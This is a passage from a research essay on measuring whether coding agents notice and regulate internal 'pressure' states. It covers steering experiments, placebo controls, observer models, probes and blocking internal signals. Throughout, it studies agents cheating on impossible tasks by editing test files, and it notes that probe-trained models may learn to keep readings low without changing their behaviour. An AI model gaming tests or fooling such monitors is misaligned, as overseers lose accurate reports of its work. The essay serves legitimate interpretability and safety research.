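These two look more like regulation on this measure, but both had become worse at correcting errors. A model that reacts less to rejection because it has become less sensitive to mistakes has not regulated anything. Of the four possibilities, this is closest to a state that never fully arose.

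Jhaveri and colleagues made the comparison with neutral replies after seeing their main results, and they trained the joyful and document versions only once each. Gemma 3 27B may also be a poor choice of model, since it was one of two out of seven in which Berg and Kaiser found no robust effect of hidden positive or negative states on later choices. The same training might produce a clearer result in a model with stronger effects.

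### Changing the state but not the text

Two models that continue the same transcript have different weights, so they could differ in many ways besides how they handle pressure. Comparing a model with itself is cleaner. Since the same model reaches almost the same state each time it reads the same text, researchers have to steer it to produce a different state.

This test should distinguish three kinds of agent. Suppose researchers raise the pressure direction while the agent reads a fixed transcript of eight failures. An unregulated agent should cheat more often. An agent following a rule about contradictory tests should carry on as before, because the tests haven't changed. An agent that regulates itself should stop, ask for help or review its assumptions more often, and its cheating should rise little or not at all. If researchers lower the direction instead, the self-regulating agent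 should do these things less often.

Berg and Kaiser's experiments, in which steering changed how much a model liked a meaningless place, show how to separate the effect of a state from the effect of the words it produces. After a steered model had written its descriptions, they compared the results it had stored while writing with those stored when it processed the same words again without steering. The words alone affected the model's later choice, and the original stored results had a further effect. They also reversed the steering while the model reprocessed descriptions that favoured one place, which could reverse its preference.

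But a state can influence a model's decision directly, without the model noticing the state, just as tiredness can make a person irritable without their realising they are tired. In the same experiments, steering affected a model's choice about as much when the passages described another person's visits.

### Placebo runs

In a placebo run, researchers follow the same procedure but leave out the ingredient that is supposed to matter. This control is necessary because models can act out an effect without the ingredient, as they did with Black and Bloom's fake drugs. Aoki and colleagues used random scores as their placebo. For an agent with a trained pause, researchers could tell it that it is about to be steered and then not steer it. If it pauses as often as it does with real steering, it is responding to the message.

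Random directions are the usual control for steering, but Berg and Kaiser point out that these carry little meaning a model could interpret. So they built three meaningful directions unrelated to good and bad: indoors versus outdoors, large versus small, and fast versus slow. In the five models with a clear effect, these changed the choices less than the original direction did. Some of them pushed the choice the same way whether the researchers added or subtracted them, which suggests that the models tend to avoid steered passages in general. If the researchers had only added or only subtracted the directions, this would have looked like a response to the concept.

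The wording of the question can also mislead. Berg and Kaiser asked models which place they would rather continue in and, separately, which they would rather avoid. In Qwen3-32B, the effect came entirely from the question about avoiding. A study of regulation should ask an agent both whether it ought to stop and whether it ought to go on, because an agent that had merely become more inclined to say yes would agree to both.

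### What another model can tell from the text

A model has privileged access to its state only if an outside observer could not work the state out from the text. Aoki and colleagues illustrate this with temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Earlier research found that a model could correctly state its own temperature after writing a sentence, which looks like introspection. Later work found that the answer followed the style of the sentence. Models asked to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature, and those asked to write a factual one reported a low temperature, whatever the real setting was. Another model that read the same text judged the temperature just as well.

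For the coding agent, the equivalent is to give its transcript to a second model and ask how much pressure the agent was under. If the second model's estimates match the probe as closely as the agent's own reports do, those reports provide no evidence of noticing. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) helps with choosing the second model. It tests observers that share an assistant's weights and answer questions about its behaviour, and compares them with several alternatives. One is a more capable model that reads only the transcript. Another uses larger models that are trained on the same examples as the observer but do not share the assistant's weights. The comparison with these larger models matters because an observer may learn a lot about how a particular assistant tends to behave just from studying many examples.

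*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on reading models' internal workings, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. In one of the negative results it cites, tools for reading activations were no better than reading the transcript for predicting a model's behaviour in changed circumstances.

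Not everyone would accept even a clear advantage over the second model as evidence of introspection. Singh and colleagues argue that we should expect a model to explain its own internals better than another model can, because it already works in its own representational space, while the other model has to learn a translation. They attribute the advantage to architecture rather than to introspection in the psychological sense. For regulation, though, either kind of advantage would be enough, provided the agent acted on it.

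### Whether the agent still recognises failure

An agent that no longer registers failure can do well on most of these tests, because it would have a calm tone, low readings and little reason to cheat. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted too much task badness from Qwen, it stopped cheating because it misread failed tests as passed.

Ordinary benchmarks are unlikely to catch this. At that dose, Qwen lost a few points on maths and general knowledge, but its scores held steady on an instruction-following test and even on AbstentionBench, which checks whether models decline questions that have no good answer. A model can evidently recognise such questions and still misread the result of its own test run.

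Researchers have to check for regulation on the same kind of task and at the same moment. After each failure, they can see whether the agent reports the failed test in its next reply, and whether it points out the contradiction once there is enough evidence. They should also include correct work, as Jhaveri and colleagues did, so that an agent can't score well by treating everything as wrong.

### The objection that training shapes the measures too

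Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that current methods cannot reliably measure an AI system's welfare. They take no position on whether models could have inner states that matter morally. Their argument also casts doubt on measures of pressure.

A developer's training shapes both the model and whatever counts as evidence about it. Training can increase or reduce the distress in a model's text, and fine-tuning can reshape patterns in its activations. Xiao and colleagues think a faulty measure of a model's welfare could stay in use indefinitely, because nothing outside the measurements would visibly go wrong. By contrast, when an automated system in Michigan wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of unemployment fraud, a lawsuit forced changes to it.

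Agreement among measures is much less convincing in a model than in a person, because every measure of a model depends on the same trainable weights. Xiao and colleagues point out that nobody can coach a person to change their hormones, brain activity and behaviour all at once so that they give the same false impression. They cite a study in which researchers fine-tuned a model on about 600 questions and answers asserting that it was conscious. The model's preferences changed on 20 subjects that were not in the training data, including shutdown and the privacy of its thoughts. Several measures could therefore agree because the same training had affected all of them.

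Jhaveri and colleagues reply that the states they study exist only insofar as they explain what a model does. If training changes one sign of a state but leaves the rest of the model's behaviour alone, we should conclude that there was no such state. If training changes all the signs along with the behaviour, it has changed the state, and the measure has worked as intended.

The reply works well for pressure because we can check whether the coding agent edited the test file. Xiao and colleagues ask for this kind of outside check, and it can show that a probe is wrong when the probe fails to predict what the agent does. They would probably accept the reply in this case, since they want rules for AI systems to rest on harms that outsiders can verify.

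The reply works less well for regulation. The test file shows what the agent did, but not whether noticing its own tendency influenced what it did. Xiao and colleagues say that harmful behaviour does not confirm any particular inner state, because it could come from badly chosen objectives or ordinary incompetence. Good behaviour is just as ambiguous. Training a model directly against a probe can also make the probe less reliable, because the model may learn to keep the reading low without changing what it does.

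Researchers can reduce the problem by keeping some measures out of training and building new probes afterward, but more measures of the same kind will not remove it. They have to interfere with the noticing to find out whether it makes a difference.

### Blocking the noticing

The most direct test is to stop a well-behaved agent from noticing the pressure it is under and see whether it starts cheating again. If its good behaviour depends on noticing, the behaviour should disappear.

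In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang and colleagues replaced an internal signal while the model was running and found reports that had matched the signal without depending on it. They call this fault causal bypass. Similarly, an agent could accurately report rising pressure and behave well for a reason unrelated to having noticed it.

An easy version of the experiment would use an agent that receives its report as text. At each step, a copy of the agent rates its own pressure, and a program inserts the rating into the working conversation. Researchers would then withhold the rating in some runs and replace it with one from a different run in others. If cheating changes with the inserted rating, the agent is using it. This wouldn't show whether the agent can use information about its state without a written report.

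The harder version blocks the information inside the network. Researchers would first find the components that carry information about pressure to the agent's reports. While the agent works on an impossible task, they would hold those components at the values they had early in the run, before the failures built up. The error messages, the instructions and the pressure state itself would all stay as they were. The results should depend on what the training had done:

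| What training did | Pressure reading | Cheating when noticing is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented the state | Low | Stays low |
| Taught the agent to hide the state | High | No change |
| Taught a rule | High or low | Stays low |
| Taught regulation | Rises before the agent changes course | Rises |

A rise in cheating could also mean that the block had damaged the agent. Researchers should therefore repeat the experiment early in a task, when there is little pressure to notice, and compare:

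effect of noticing = (blocked − unblocked, high pressure) − (blocked − unblocked, low pressure)

Suppose blocking raises cheating from 20% to 55% late in the task, and from 10% to 12% early on. The effect of noticing is then 35 − 2 = 33 percentage points. Blocking the same number of unrelated components should have no such effect. The agent should still point out the contradiction between the tests, because otherwise the block may have raised cheating by stopping it from seeing the problem.

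A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the agent might still get the same information by another route. Tang and colleagues found that their models used overlapping but distinct components to pass on natural and replaced values. If researchers designed the block using injected pressure, it could miss the route that natural pressure takes. Before drawing any conclusion, they would have to confirm that the blocked agent can no longer report its pressure in unsteered runs.

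If cheating rises, researchers would keep the block in place and write the current probe reading into the conversation to learn whether the agent had lost the information or the ability to use it. If it had lost only the information, it should go back to reporting the contradiction, and its cheating should fall from 55% to about 20%.
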